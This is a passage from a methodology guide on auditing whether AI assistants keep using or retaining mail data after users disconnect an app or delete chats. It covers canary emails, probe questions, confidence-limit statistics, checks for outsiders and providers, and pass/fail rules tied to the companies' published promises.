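7. **Score every reply**, then compare the groups.

The immediate check should catch a token that still works or an open chat that keeps using the mail. Waiting three days for the next check gives background software time to rewrite a memory summary, perhaps from records that should no longer be in use. The tester should time the last check from the deletion request. If a provider allows itself 30 days to remove a chat, it hasn't broken that promise if the canary is still there on day 20.

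Each check needs its own set of accounts because of write-back. A tester who can't create enough accounts for every check should save the ones they have for the last check, because only that check can test a deletion deadline.

At each check, the tester should try:

- **Direct questions**, such as "When is my clinic appointment?" and "What do you still know from my mail?"
- **Indirect tasks**, such as suggesting a time for the dentist or ideas for the weekend, whose answers would change if the assistant used a canary.
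- **Attempts to read the account**, such as "Open my newest email" and a search for the fresh canary. If the assistant had shared its access with a helper agent, the tester should try these through the helper too, because models often misjudge which permissions survive a revocation.
- **Scheduled tasks.** The tester sends an email that matches the trigger and waits to see whether either task runs.
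- **Anything the assistant offers unprompted.** OpenAI explains that ChatGPT can suggest prompts based on connected apps, so a canary could appear before the tester has typed a word.

The tester should ask several differently worded questions, each in a new chat. Ding and colleagues found that memory systems often "forget" by lowering a record's rank, which leaves it available to the right query. Saleh and colleagues found that 3,081 of 3,088 successful recoveries came from the first question, but their model could usually read its whole memory, unlike assistants that search a large store.

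According to Google, turning Gemini's Keep Activity setting back on restores access to previously connected apps. It is unclear whether that includes apps the user disconnected by hand. To find out, the tester can disconnect the mail app, switch the setting off and back on, and ask Gemini for the newest email.

Software should search the full text of each reply for the canaries and parts of them. A second model can look for paraphrases if a person checks a sample of its judgments. The tester should first try the scoring software on replies known to contain canaries, and should record refusals separately from replies such as "I don't know". Vekaria and colleagues repeated each prompt three times and reported the majority answer. This is sensible when measuring usual behaviour, but a leak test should count a disclosure even if it appears in only one of the three replies.

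### How much a clean result proves

If an assistant leaks in a proportion *p* of accounts, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent accounts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest leak rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 200 accounts, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. For 20 accounts, it is about 14%. Dividing three by the number of accounts gives nearly the same answers and is easier to remember.

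| Accounts with no leaks | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Saleh and colleagues used a two-sided interval, so their upper limit for no failures in 20 cases is 16.8%. A tester who only wants to know how high the leak rate could be can use the one-sided limit, but should choose which limit to use before seeing the results.

Small tests often miss real problems. If 5% of accounts leak, a test of 20 will find nothing 36% of the time.

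The trials also have to be independent. Asking 200 questions in one account gives very little information about other accounts, because a single deletion job either worked there or didn't. Ten canaries in each of 20 accounts have much the same problem, so it is safer to count them as 20 trials than as 200. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* similarly resamples whole dialogues, not single questions, to estimate uncertainty.

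Only accounts that passed the recall check count towards the result. If the assistant recalled the canaries in just 12 of 20 accounts, finding no leaks in those 12 still leaves a possible leak rate of up to 22%, compared with 14% if all 20 had passed.

Indirect tasks need a comparison with the never-exposed group. Suppose the assistant avoids Tuesday mornings when suggesting a dentist appointment for 30 of 50 disconnected accounts, compared with 16 of 50 accounts that were never exposed to the canary. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 47, so the assistant is probably still using the fact.

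Showing that the assistant *isn't* using the fact is harder. If both groups avoid Tuesdays 30% of the time, the tester needs about 114 accounts in each group to rule out a difference of more than ten points. The falconry canary needs far fewer accounts. If assistants almost never suggest falconry by chance, 59 accounts with no mention of it are enough to rule out a mention rate above 5%.

### What outsiders can check

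A journalist, regulator or careful user can do everything described so far without the provider's help, though probably not with 200 accounts. Vekaria and colleagues had to reuse a Google account for some assistants because Google limits how many accounts can share a phone number. They cleared its history and the assistant's memory between experiments, but acknowledged that the provider might have kept data on its servers. A deletion test can't rely on that kind of clearing, because its purpose is to find out whether clearing removes the data.

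An outsider can also compare what different services record about the disconnection. *Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (2024) counts it as a violation if the choice a website stores differs from the one the user made. After a user disconnects a mail account, the assistant's settings should show it as disconnected, and the mail account's list of apps with access should no longer include the assistant. Privacy International's *Claude* advises users to remove Claude from that list themselves. A tester should check the list before removing it, because afterwards the list can't show whether the disconnect button worked.

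Vekaria and colleagues also recorded the traffic leaving the browser. That wouldn't reveal whether a connector was still reading mail, because those requests usually go straight from the provider's servers to the mail service. In some organisations, administrators can check OpenAI's logs, which record when someone disconnected an app and what ChatGPT has requested from it. A request dated after the disconnection would be strong evidence of a fault.

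An outsider can confirm that a copy exists if a canary leaks, but can't prove deletion, because the tester's questions may have missed a copy. Some copies can't be found by questioning the assistant at all. For example, once human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deletes the original.

### What the provider can check

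The provider can search its systems directly, and should look for each canary, and each part of a split one, in live records, search indexes, caches, logs and history files. It should also restore an old backup in a separate test system and confirm that the deletion runs again before the assistant can read anything. Because a text search won't find a paraphrase, the provider should use provenance to list every record derived from the canary emails and check what happened to each one.

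For records that are only blocked, the provider should check what the memory store returns before the model writes a reply. Shen and colleagues measured this separately from what the agent then did. If the filter fails but the model doesn't mention the clinic, the user sees nothing wrong, but the next model might mention it. The provider should therefore count any blocked record that reaches the context as a failure.

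The connector's logs should show no successful requests to the mailbox after revocation. A request that the mail service rejected is less serious, but it means some part of the assistant has not been updated to reflect the disconnection.

The staff and software that carry out deletions shouldn't be able to tell test accounts from real ones. Otherwise, the provider may measure a deletion process that works only for its canaries. The provider also needs different tests to find out whether a model has trained on a canary.

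### Pass and fail rules

The rules below cover only promises that the companies have published. OpenAI and Google both warn that information in old chats may remain available after a user disconnects an app, so finding a canary there doesn't show that either company broke a promise. The result may still be bad for Maya, and a tester should report it as the product's behaviour.

| Promise | When to test | Fail | Pass |
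|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting ends access (OpenAI, Mistral AI) | At once and after three days | A reply contains the canary sent after disconnection | No reply contains it, and the logs show no successful request |
| Disconnecting Gmail stops mailbox monitoring (OpenAI) | When a matching email arrives | The task runs on that email | The task doesn't run in any account |
| Deleted chats go within 30 days, with stated exceptions (OpenAI) | Day 31, cleaned-up group | A copy remains and no exception covers it | A search of the store finds nothing outside the exceptions |
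| Deleting a chat deletes the mail data kept with it (Anthropic) | Day 31, a date the tester has to choose | The retrieved email remains in storage | A search of the store finds no copy |
| No permanent copy of mail exists beyond the conversation (Mistral AI) | After deleting every conversation | The canary remains anywhere else | A search of the store finds no copy |
| Disconnecting and deleting the chats stops Gemini using the information (Google) | Day 14, a date the tester has to choose | A reply uses the canary | No reply uses it, and the limit on the leak rate is below 5% |

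The tester has to find the page for the exact product, because Anthropic has different rules for two products that both work in Slack. Its *Data retention policy* promises that disconnecting a Claude account from the Claude in Slack app deletes the conversations in that app from Anthropic's servers within 30 days. For Claude Tag, *Data lifecycle* states that memory and unfinished routines remain until someone takes an action that deletes them. A canary that is still present on day 31 could therefore be a breach of the first rule but consistent with the second.

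One confirmed leak is enough to show that an absolute promise, such as "we delete this within 30 days", was broken. The limits in the statistics table apply only when a test finds no leaks. Before reporting a failure, the tester should check that the canary never appeared in the unexposed accounts and that the cleanup missed no chat or file. An unguessable code is very unlikely to appear by chance, but a single mention of falconry could, so the tester should compare how often falconry comes up in the exposed and unexposed accounts.

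The test is inconclusive if the assistant can't recall the canaries for the still-connected group either. The questions may no longer elicit them, perhaps because the provider changed the model during the month. The test is also inconclusive if too few accounts passed the recall check to meet the limit the tester set in advance. For an outsider, 59 accounts and a limit of 5% is a reasonable target. A provider can create accounts easily and should aim for at least 299, which lowers the limit to 1%.

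If a provider adopted the notice suggested for Maya, it would be promising to stop using the assistant's notes at once and delete them within seven days. It would need two rules. On the first day, M1 mustn't enter any context, although it may still be in storage. On the eighth day, a search of the live store must find neither M1 nor anything derived from it, apart from the chats and files Maya chose to keep. The provider should test backups separately, on the day it said the last one would expire.

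An outside tester who finds no leaks should report the numbers instead of declaring the data deleted: "We found no leaks in 59 accounts where the assistant had previously recalled the information. At 95% confidence, fewer than about 5% of similar accounts would leak in response to these questions."
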